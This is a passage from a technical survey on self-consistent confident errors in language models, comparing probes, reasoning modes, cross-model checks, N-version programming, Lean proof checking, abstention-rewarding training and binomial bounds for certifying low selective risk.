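The second probe raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors for every model and question set. The gain was 0.015 to 0.082 when training and test questions came from the same set, and 0.05 to 0.10 when they came from different sets. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters helped a little. Larger models helped more, and at a given size, a model from a different family helped more than one from the same family.

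Part of the gain probably comes from the larger model's knowledge. When Qwen2.5-72B judged the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, the best value of λ was 1, so the smaller model's own probe contributed nothing. Someone who can run the 72-billion-parameter model on every question might do better to have it answer the questions itself. An AUROC of 0.87 also doesn't determine the lowest error rate that abstention can reach.

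### Reasoning makes errors fewer and more alike

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The effect of this on confident errors is hard to isolate by comparing reasoning models with ordinary ones, because they also differ in training data and size. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoids this problem by using Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing its weights.

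Althoubi ran the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 on 1,171 problems, eight times each. The mathematics problems, from MATH-500, AIME and AMC, have open answers. The others are graduate-level science questions with four options, from GPQA-Diamond, and questions on many subjects with ten options, from MMLU-Pro. Including four other models run for comparison, the experiment produced 74,944 samples, half of them from Qwen3.

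The main measure is the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random from the samples, are identical. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index for a problem is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where the sum is over the different wrong answers. Suppose the right answer is 10, and eight samples give 10 twice, 12 four times, and 15 and 20 once each. Six samples are wrong, which makes 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs, and 4 × 3 = 12 of these match. The index is 12/30, or 0.4, and a majority vote picks the wrong answer 12. If all six wrong answers were different, the index would be 0 and the right answer would win with two votes. If all six were 12, the index would be 1, and 75% agreement would support a wrong answer.

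The table shows the average index over problems with at least two wrong answers, and the share of problems the model got mostly wrong, meaning fewer than half of its usable samples were right.

| Problems | Parameters | Collision index, reasoning off → on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8 billion | 0.38 → 0.51 | 11% → 3% |
| MATH-500 | 32 billion | 0.30 → 0.49 | 12% → 3% |
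| AIME | 8 billion | 0.14 → 0.26 | 80% → 17% |
| AIME | 32 billion | 0.10 → 0.19 | 79% → 14% |
| AMC | 8 billion | 0.22 → 0.25 | 31% → 6% |
| AMC | 32 billion | 0.16 → 0.59 | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8 billion | 0.65 → 0.77 | 47% → 34% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32 billion | 0.61 → 0.74 | 39% → 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8 billion | 0.60 → 0.75 | 21% → 15% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32 billion | 0.59 → 0.77 | 19% → 11% |

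The collision index rose in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability of this would be 1 in 1,024. They are not fully independent, because they involve only two models and the same five sets of problems. Four of the ten differences are also small enough that each, on its own, could be due to chance.

With reasoning on, the model fails mainly on harder problems, which might produce identical errors regardless of mode. To control for this, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where the model made at least two errors in each mode. The index rose in nine of the ten comparisons, and the tenth had too few such problems to use.

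Reasoning also prevented many errors. The share of mostly wrong problems fell in every comparison, from 37% to 14% on average. Multiplying the average index by the number of problems with at least two wrong answers combines these two opposing effects into a rough measure of total repeated error. For the smaller model, reasoning lowers this product from 44 to 13 on MATH-500, but only from 88 to 77 on the hard science questions of GPQA-Diamond. The product falls in all nine comparisons for which Althoubi gives the numbers of problems.

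Reasoning lowers the error rate before any abstention, but a threshold on agreement then separates right answers from wrong ones less well. On the four sets other than MATH-500, turning reasoning on lowered the AUROC of agreement from 0.87 to 0.81 for the smaller model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the larger one.

Adding other confidence scores did not solve this. Althoubi tried seven ways of giving confident samples more weight in the vote, with eight models and five sets of problems, and none of the 280 combinations clearly beat a plain majority vote. In a formula that combined six scores for the smaller Qwen3, a high token probability counted in favour of an answer with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. Althoubi conjectures that the reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model writes it, so a high probability reflects commitment more than correctness. However,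 the larger model did not show the reversal.

### High agreement in a commercial model

The selective risk at high agreement can be far higher than it was for these small models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family by 53 members of a graduate course, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA-Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the runs, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those runs. The error rate over all runs was 52%. Abstaining whenever agreement was below 80% would therefore have cut coverage by 23% and the error rate by only four percentage points.

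GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, did better when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Its error rate was 42% overall and 28% in the 59% of runs with high agreement.

The 48% is a weak basis for estimating how other systems behave. The students wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record which version of the model they used. Ding repeated part of the experiment with a fixed model version on 48 questions. GPT-4.1's repeated answers again agreed with each other more than the mini model's did (89% against 82% on average), though both models got 48% of the questions right. A few GPQA questions also seem to be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key, which would make some right answers look like confident errors.

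Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content in every order on only 56% of the questions, and the mini model's on 35%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Shuffling the options between samples can expose this false agreement, but only on multiple-choice questions.

Ding also tested three newer models from Anthropic on 48 GPQA questions, with ten samples per question. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the answer was wrong 43% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These numbers also need caution, because Opus got only 58% of the questions right, while Althoubi measured about 70% on the full GPQA-Diamond set for Qwen3-32B, an older open model. The 48 questions may be unusually hard, or the grading may be faulty, and either would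 inflate the share of confident errors.

### Stated confidence in frontier models

Most of the recent evidence on the most capable models concerns the confidence that a model states in words. The most direct evidence comes from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), in which frontier models from six labs answered questions as agents and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They gave a confidence above 80 for 120 of their 167 wrong answers (72%) and below 50 for only 15.

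In one condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers, nearly all of its total, with a confidence of 90 or more. Its stated confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, but only 83% were correct. A threshold of 90 would therefore decline almost nothing and leave a selective risk of 17%. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its answers over more of the confidence scale, so a threshold could divide them into answers to keep and answers to decline.

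Average calibration has improved between model generations. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gives an expected calibration error of 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 7 for Claude Opus 4.6. The error was 20 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A human tester still had the lowest error.

The same benchmark also has evidence that these scores tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. It reports the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time. If it had given every answer a confidence of 76%, its Brier score would have been 0.76 × 0.24, or 0.18. Its actual score was 0.10, so it must have given right answers higher confidence on average. But an average gap of 7 points between confidence and accuracy is far too coarse to establish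 whether the most confident answers have an error rate of 1% or 0.01%.

Calibration can be much worse on unfamiliar work. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled 10 of the conjectures. Selecting conjectures this way widens the gap, because a model that picks the problems with its highest estimates will tend to pick ones it has overestimated. Failing to settle a conjecture is also different from giving a wrong answer. Still, the result is a reason for caution when using a model's forecasts of its own success to decide which tasks to give it.

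*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) tested whether models could predict if they would refuse a request. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made 80% of its errors at its highest confidence level. Because the models were predicting their own behaviour, this figure may not carry over to factual questions.

A developer's figures can show how readily a model guesses without showing how confident it is in its wrong answers. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 compares it with Mythos 5 on factual questions answered without looking anything up. The newer model abstained less often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

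### What causes confident errors

The best-supported explanation is that training after the initial text-prediction stage makes a model's confidence less reliable. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied base models, which have learned only to predict text. They measured a model's confidence by how often its sampled answers agreed in meaning. Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated on this measure, although nobody had trained them to be.

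Their theory explains why this might happen. Suppose a base model assigns 70% probability to one answer on each of many questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. Lowering those probabilities a little would improve its predictions of text, and training should make such an easy improvement. But this requires the model to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. With a long chain of reasoning it often can't, because the answer depends on steps it has not yet written. Reinforcement learning also removes the pressure to correct the probabilities, since it rewards preferred answers instead of accurate predictions of text.

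Nakkiran and colleagues proved that calibration is equivalent to the absence of such improvements, but they have only partly proved that training finds them. In tests on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, instruction-tuned models and base models that reasoned step by step were less reliably calibrated than base models that answered directly. The result for step-by-step reasoning fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes errors more alike.

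Simhi and colleagues found confident errors in all three base models they tested, so further training can't be the only cause of them, though it can make confidence less trustworthy. Instruction tuning did not always increase the share of confident errors. In Mistral on Natural Questions, it lowered the share from 40% to 29% when confidence was measured by token probability, but raised it from 20% to 31% when confidence was measured by semantic entropy.

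False beliefs that are common in the training text may also cause confident errors, though Tan and colleagues suggest this only as a possibility. If such beliefs were the main cause, models trained on similar text should make the same errors. The evidence is mixed. Only 9.6% of one model's self-consistent errors recurred in a second model. But when GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got one of Ding's questions wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases (71%), against an expected 38%.

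These figures differ partly because the studies counted different questions. Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, each of which had only three wrong options. Tan and colleagues started from all the self-consistent errors of a 14-billion-parameter model, and a model five times as large could probably answer many of those questions correctly. Neither comparison can distinguish a shared misconception from a flawed question. One could do so by training two models on texts that differ only in whether they contain a particular false claim, and checking which model repeats it.

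Experiments show that the wording of a question, or at least the framing around it, can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Simhi and colleagues changed only the introduction, and models gave wrong answers to questions they could otherwise answer correctly. When Ding changed only the order of the options, the majority answer often changed too. It is less certain whether some questions have a wrong reading so tempting that every sample follows it. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong on 28% of the GPQA questions for every student who ran them, whatever prompt the student had written. A tempting wrong option would produce this pattern, but so would a false belief or an error in the answer key.

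Training that rewards lucky guesses and doesn't penalise wrong ones encourages models to answer when they should abstain. But that alone would not make a model make the same guess fifteen times in a row.

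## Lowering the floor with evidence beyond the model's own confidence

In the 10,000-case example, the 30 confident errors have the same score as 6,000 right answers, so no threshold can separate them, but a second check might. Suppose the check rejects 90% of wrong answers and passes 95% of right ones. Of the 6,030 top-scoring answers, it passes 5,700 right ones and 3 wrong ones. Selective risk falls from 0.50% to about 0.05%, which meets the target of one error in a thousand, and coverage falls only from 60% to 57%.

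The calculation is simplest in odds. Before the check, the odds of an error in this group are 30 to 6,000, or 0.005. Then

odds of error after the check = odds before × P(pass | wrong) / P(pass | right)

Here the last factor is 0.10/0.95, so the check cuts the odds of an error by roughly a factor of ten. With three such checks in a row, the system would make one error in about 170,000 answers and still answer 51% of all cases.

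These figures assume that each check catches 90% of the errors that reach it. Engineers usually measure a check's catch rate on errors in general, but here the remaining errors are ones the model made with its highest confidence. If the cause of the model's errors also affects the check, the catch rate will be lower. If half of the 30 errors pass, 15 remain among 5,715 answers, a selective risk of 0.26%. At most five can pass if the system is to meet the 0.1% target. The benefit of a second check therefore depends mostly on whether it fails on the same cases as the model.

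### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced this question long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and the system compares the programs' outputs. Some of these systems abstained when the outputs differed. In the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, a large enough difference between two programs' outputs disconnected the system. In a railway system around Gothenburg, such a difference turned the signals red.

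If two programs fail independently, each on one input in 10,000, they fail together on one in 100 million. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs do fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

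Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the cases, while independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed.

One shared mistake came in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at any one of them between the other two is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They also raise the possibility that testing removes the faults peculiar to one program and leaves the shared ones. They stress that the result comes from one small application, and that N-version programming can still be useful, though it is less reliable than the theory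 of independent failures predicts.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked each for a version in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million further cases, two or more of those 48 failed on the same case 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent.

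Majority voting among three programs still removed two thirds of the failures, cutting the rate from an average of 387 per million cases for a single program to 131. If the programs had failed independently at the same average rate, a three-way vote would have failed less than once in two million cases. Because their failures were correlated, the actual rate was more than 250 times higher.

The two experiments led to different explanations of why programs fail together. Knight and Leveson thought none of the shared faults came from the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier project. Ron and colleagues trace most of the agents' errors to hard or ambiguous passages in the same document. If they are right, a clearer specification would remove some of the shared errors, whereas adding more models would do little about them.

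Both experiments count cases where programs fail together, even if their wrong outputs differ. A system that declines whenever outputs differ would catch some of these cases, so the counts overstate how many errors it would miss.

### Language models as checks on each other

An agreement check between two language models fails only when both give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured part of this risk by calculating how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. They used the published answers of 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average agreement between pairs of models was 60%, against 33% by chance. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, it was 42%, against 13% by chance.

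The difference can determine whether a system meets a strict target. Suppose a second model is also wrong on half of the 30 confident errors, and the system answers only when the two models agree, which they do on 95% of the right answers. If their wrong answers match 33% of the time, five errors pass and the selective risk is 0.09%. If they match 60% of the time, nine errors pass and the risk is 0.16%.

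Choosing models from different companies reduced the overlap only a little. On Helm, sharing a developer was associated with about 2 percentage points more agreement on errors, while a rise of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with more than 5 points. So better models tend to make more similar mistakes. But they are also wrong less often, so a pair of better models doesn't necessarily make more shared errors in total.

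Faulty answer keys inflate all such measurements. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" option. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was right. A very strict target makes this problem worse, because the few remaining disagreements with the key are the ones most likely to result from errors in the key.

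#### Nine judges and 67 models

Adding more models has quickly diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. From the average correlation φ between the errors of k judges, one can estimate how many independent votes they are worth:

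effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth no more than 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, about the same as the best single judge. Answering only when all nine judges agreed would have lowered the error rate from 28% to 9.1%, while answering 32% of the items. Independent judges, however, would have been right on 99.99% of their unanimous verdicts. Some of the remaining errors may be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree.

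Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied systems that always return one member model's answer, chosen either by a vote or by sending the question to the most suitable model. Their accuracy can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Across 67 models, β was 5.2% on a set of 330 competition mathematics problems. This estimate rests on only 17 problems that every model got wrong, and its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

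Pairwise correlations can't predict how often all the models fail together. For example, three models might face four equally common kinds of question. If all three fail on the first kind and a different one fails on each of the others, every model is wrong half the time, every pair fails together a quarter of the time, and all three fail together a quarter of the time. If instead none fails on the first kind and a different pair fails on each of the others, the individual and pairwise error rates are the same, but all three never fail together. In Chen's data, an estimate based on the pairwise correlations put β at 2.3%, less than half the measured rate. Anyone who relies on agreement among several models has to measure how often the whole group fails.

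A system that may abstain can do better than 1 − β on the questions it answers, because it can decline when the models are wrong in different ways. Kohli's judges were all wrong on 51 items. They gave the same wrong label on 29 and different wrong labels on the other 22, so a rule that required unanimity would have declined those 22.

#### When two models accept the same false claim

Many systems use a second model to approve or reject the first model's answer instead of producing its own. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined a simple version in which two models judge the same fixed claims. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

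p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second comes from correlation. In tests that used probes to read the judgements of 15 open models from their activations, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8% and 8.9%. With another type of probe, this share was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

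Gorbett and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters more than family when choosing an overseer, but their formula leads to a different conclusion at low error rates. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors in their tests because the models were wrong so often. If each model accepts 1% of false claims, chance alone gives an overlap of 0.01%, while a correlation of 0.26 adds 0.26 percentage points. Almost all the shared error then comes from correlation, so reducing the correlation is worth much more. It is unknown whether models this accurate would have the same correlation.

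The same work gives a way to find some shared errors without labelled data. Both models judge a claim and, separately, its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if both models do this, they share an error. The method misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. It can therefore give only a lower bound on the number of shared errors, but high-stakes use needs an upper bound.

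### Tests, records and proofs

A second language model is trained on much the same text as the first, so checks that use evidence from other sources have a better chance of catching errors that both models make.

Running a program on test cases gives evidence beyond the model's own confidence, but this evidence has limits. In the experiment with coding agents, all 48 programs passed 200 tests and then failed on an average of 387 cases per million. A program with that failure rate passes 200 random tests 93% of the time, while one that fails on 1% of inputs passes only 13% of the time. A test suite of this size therefore catches most bad programs but usually misses rare faults.

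For factual answers, the evidence can be a database. A hospital could compare a dose proposed by a model with the range in its drug formulary, and a tenfold overdose would fail the check however high the model's confidence. The check can't be applied to a drug that is missing from the formulary, and it wouldn't catch a permitted dose of the wrong drug.

Looser comparisons with stored data can also produce a confidence score. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for image-captioning models in *Leveraging Data to Say No*. Their method finds similar images in a reference collection, averages numerical representations of their captions, and measures how close the new caption is to that average. It also compares the result with scores for deliberately wrong captions. The resulting scores were a better basis for declining captions than a direct comparison of image and caption. The method needs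 no access to the captioning model, but it computes the representations with a separate model, which Sarkar and colleagues assume is unlikely to make the same mistakes.

#### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A proof checker goes furthest in removing the need to trust the model. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is the most popular software for this among mathematicians. Writing formal proofs used to take enormous effort. The proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres took about 20 years of human work, but in 2026 Anthropic used AI to produce one of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

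On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It has 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics) certified it as correct, in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their reasons make no reference to how confident the model was, or to its record on other problems. They had established four things:

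1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid according to several separate proof checkers.

A sound proof checker has P(pass | wrong) equal to zero, so the error rate among accepted proofs is also zero. This holds even if the model's attempts are usually wrong, since the checker rejects the wrong ones and they only reduce coverage.

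The checker must be sound, however. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean users export important proofs and run them through several checkers, hoping that a bug in one will be absent from the others. This is N-version programming again, and it has the same weakness. In 2026, when AI had become very good at finding bugs, people found several in Lean's own checker and in others. One response was to build more checkers. Another was con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that con-leche and a separately written checker, nanoda, both accepted the full proof.

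People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to read such claims, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This error would be harmless because a false statement has no proof, but a misstatement that is true and easier to prove than the intended theorem would pass every mechanical check.

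The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement is short and experts had already approved it. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. The post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. A reader can also mistake what a proof covers. When OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and in about 38 of these the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but someone who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "proved in Lean" would have been wrong for about 13% of them.

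#### Which high-stakes tasks have a checker

Tan separates the soundness of a checker from the fidelity of the specification it checks against, and the specifications for most high-stakes tasks fall short on fidelity. Some requirements have no exact specification because experts can legitimately disagree about whether a result meets them.

| Task | What a checker can establish | What remains open |
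|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the statement is the intended one |
| Showing that a set of constraints has no solution | The certificate of impossibility is valid | Whether the constraints describe the real system |
| Software that controls access to data | A formal model of the software has certain security properties | Whether the running code matches the model, and whether those properties are enough |
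| Designing a mechanical part | The geometry meets the stated dimensions | Whether the part is safe in use |
| Prescribing a drug | The dose is within recorded limits | Whether the diagnosis and the choice of drug are right |
| Reading a scan or giving legal advice | Little beyond format, citations and consistency | Most of the question |

The access-control example is in commercial use. Lean's website describes how AWS, Amazon's cloud business, proves security properties of a model of Cedar, its language for access rules. AWS then tests the production code against that model on many inputs. The proof covers only the model, and the evidence that the production code matches it comes from testing.

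Tan tested the division of labour on part of an aircraft wing. An AI wrote a program that generates the geometry of a wing spar. The design had to pass 23 fixed, automatic checks of its shape before anyone could use it, and it passed them all at the first attempt. The calculated stresses also looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that the simulation was fine-grained enough, so an engineer still had to judge the spar's strength.

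### Rewarding abstention

Where no outside check exists, developers can still train a model to abstain more sensibly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary grading encourages models to guess instead. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

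One example is the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors. When told to give the date only if it knew it, the open model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Wrong guesses like these are expected for arbitrary facts that rarely appear in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model trained only to predict text will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

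Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points for answering and zero for abstaining. Answering is worthwhile only if p is greater than t. This is Chow's rule in another form, with abstention costing 1 − t times as much as an error. At a target of 90%, an error costs 9 points, and at 99.9% it costs 999.

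Under the 99.9% target, the 6,000 right and 30 wrong answers in the running example score 6,000 − 30 × 999, or −23,970 points, so declining every case would score better. After the independent check, the score is 5,700 − 3 × 999, or +2,703. If the check misses half the errors, the score is negative again. The score is positive exactly when the selective risk is below 0.1%.

Two methods from 2026 train models for selective prediction rather than only changing how answers are graded. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning with a reward based on the area under the risk-coverage curve. They report a substantially better trade-off between risk and coverage than other training methods achieve, on tasks both like and unlike those in training. In *SelectLLM*, Mao, Durand and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model for its performance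 on the questions it chooses to answer, and report better abstention on general knowledge, common-sense and medical questions.

The area under the risk-coverage curve is a sensible training goal because it penalises confident errors heavily. An error counts towards the selective risk at every coverage high enough to include it, and counts most when the model answers few cases. Among 10,000 cases, an error with the 1,000th highest confidence adds about 22 times as much to the area as one with the 9,000th. But the area averages over all levels of coverage, so reducing it doesn't guarantee a lower floor at the coverage an application needs.

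All of these methods work by making a model act on its uncertainty. The wrong birthdays varied from one attempt to the next, which was a usable sign of guessing, and a penalty would favor abstaining when that sign appeared. A self-consistent error, which the model repeats across attempts, gives no such sign. If a model assigns its answer a 99.95% probability of being correct, answering under the 99.9% target has an expected score of half a point, so the model will answer. If 0.5% of such answers are wrong, it loses an average of four points per answer.

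Training on many labelled questions could teach the model that its confidence is too high, but lowering its confidence in all these answers equally would leave their ranking unchanged. To improve the ranking, the model needs a feature that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The correctness probe described earlier shows that a model's activations sometimes contain such a feature, and training could teach the model to use it. But where a model has learned a false claim in the same way as a true one, a larger penalty gives it no new information about which is false. Detecting that error requires a source that does not contain the same error.

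## Proving a low error rate from calibration data

After the independent check, the running example had 3 errors in 5,703 answers, an error rate of about 0.05%, which is half the target of 0.1%. But a system with a true error rate of exactly 0.1% would do at least this well in 18% of samples of the same size. The target applies to all the cases the system will meet, not only the ones tested.

Showing that a system meets a target r requires a calibration set, which consists of labelled cases not used in training. A procedure uses this set to decide whether to issue a certificate, a statement that the selective risk is below r. If the system misses the target, the probability that the procedure certifies it anyway must be at most d, commonly set to 5% or 10%.

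### The exact binomial bound

Suppose the threshold is fixed, and the system answers n calibration cases and gets k of them wrong. If its true selective risk is b, the probability of k or fewer errors is

Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. This probability falls as b rises. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the value of b at which it equals d. If the true rate were higher than that, a result this good would have a probability below d. For 3 errors in 5,703 answers and a d of 5%, the bound is 0.136%, so the running example does not yet have its certificate.

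The bound is the 1 − d quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which a spreadsheet can compute. This form appears in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026). Geifman and El-Yaniv describe the bound as the tightest numerical bound possible in this setting.

With no errors, only the first term of the sum remains, and the condition for a certificate becomes

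(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ d, or n ≥ ln d / ln(1 − r)

For small targets this is close to ln(1/d)/r. When d is 5%, ln(1/d) is almost exactly 3. This gives the rule Tan restates for engineers, that seeing no errors in n cases bounds the error rate at roughly 3/n. The table shows how many answered cases a certificate needs at this d.

| Target | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
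| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 474,385 | 629,578 |

The developer has to choose the sample size before looking at the results. Suppose the developer plans to test 2,995 cases, finds one error, and extends the test to 4,742 cases in the hope of finding no more. A system with an error rate exactly at the 0.1% limit then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

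Lowering the failure probability d increases the required error-free sample much less than lowering the target error rate by the same factor. Reducing d fiftyfold, from 5% to 0.1%, multiplies the sample size by 2.3, while reducing the target fiftyfold multiplies it by fifty.

The calculation assumes that the answered cases are independent draws from the population the system will be used on, so ten scans of one patient do not count as ten independent cases. The guarantee holds only while the model, the prompt, the confidence score and the population of cases stay the same. Updating the model therefore requires a new certificate.

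### Why most certificates need more cases

The table applies to one threshold that the developer fixed in advance. A developer who tries K thresholds on the same cases and keeps the best has K chances to pass by luck. The simplest correction is to test each threshold at d/K, which keeps the total chance of failure to at most d. For a target of 0.1%, the required error-free sample grows from 2,995 cases to 7,598 with 100 thresholds and to 9,899 with 1,000. The increase is modest because n depends on the logarithm of K.

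Abstention increases the number of cases a developer must collect, because only answered cases count toward the error rate. At coverage c, getting n answers takes n/c cases. A target error rate of 0.01% requires about 30,000 answers, so at 20% coverage the developer must collect about 150,000 cases. If the threshold is already fixed, experts need to label only the 30,000 cases that the system answers. If the developer also uses these cases to choose the threshold, experts must label every case that some candidate threshold would accept, which can mean nearly all 150,000.

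Certification takes the most data when the true error rate is close to the target. A system whose true rate is a tenth of the target has a 74% chance of answering 2,995 cases without an error. At half the target, the chance is 22%. To give that second system an 80% chance of a certificate, the developer needs about 19,400 answered cases, with at most 12 errors allowed. For a system at four fifths of the target, the same chance requires roughly 150,000 cases.

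If the running example's true error rate is the 0.05% it showed, it needs 19,400 answers to prove it meets its target. At 57% coverage, that takes about 34,000 cases, and it had 10,000. For a target of 0.01% at 20% coverage, a system whose true error rate is half the target would need nearly a million cases.

### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, finds a threshold and certifies it on the same m calibration cases. It works as follows:

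1. Sort the calibration cases by confidence score.
2. Take the score of the middle case as the threshold.
3. Count the answers and errors at that threshold, and compute the exact binomial bound.
4. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold to answer more cases. Otherwise try a higher one. Each step halves the remaining range.
5. After log₂ m steps, rounded up, return the last threshold and its bound.

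With 5,000 cases, the search takes 13 steps, so each bound uses a failure probability of d/13. Testing all 5,000 possible thresholds would reduce that to d/5,000. With the d of 0.1% that Geifman and El-Yaniv used, an error-free sample would then have to be about 1.6 times as large to prove the same bound.

Halving the range works well if the error rate falls steadily as the threshold rises. If the error rate starts to rise again at higher thresholds, the search can miss a threshold that would have passed. The bound it returns is still valid but may be above the target, so the user has to check the bound before relying on the threshold.

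The size of the calibration set limits what this method can certify. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. In the best case, the classifier answers all 5,000 and makes no errors. The lowest target r it can then certify satisfies

(1 − r)⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001/13

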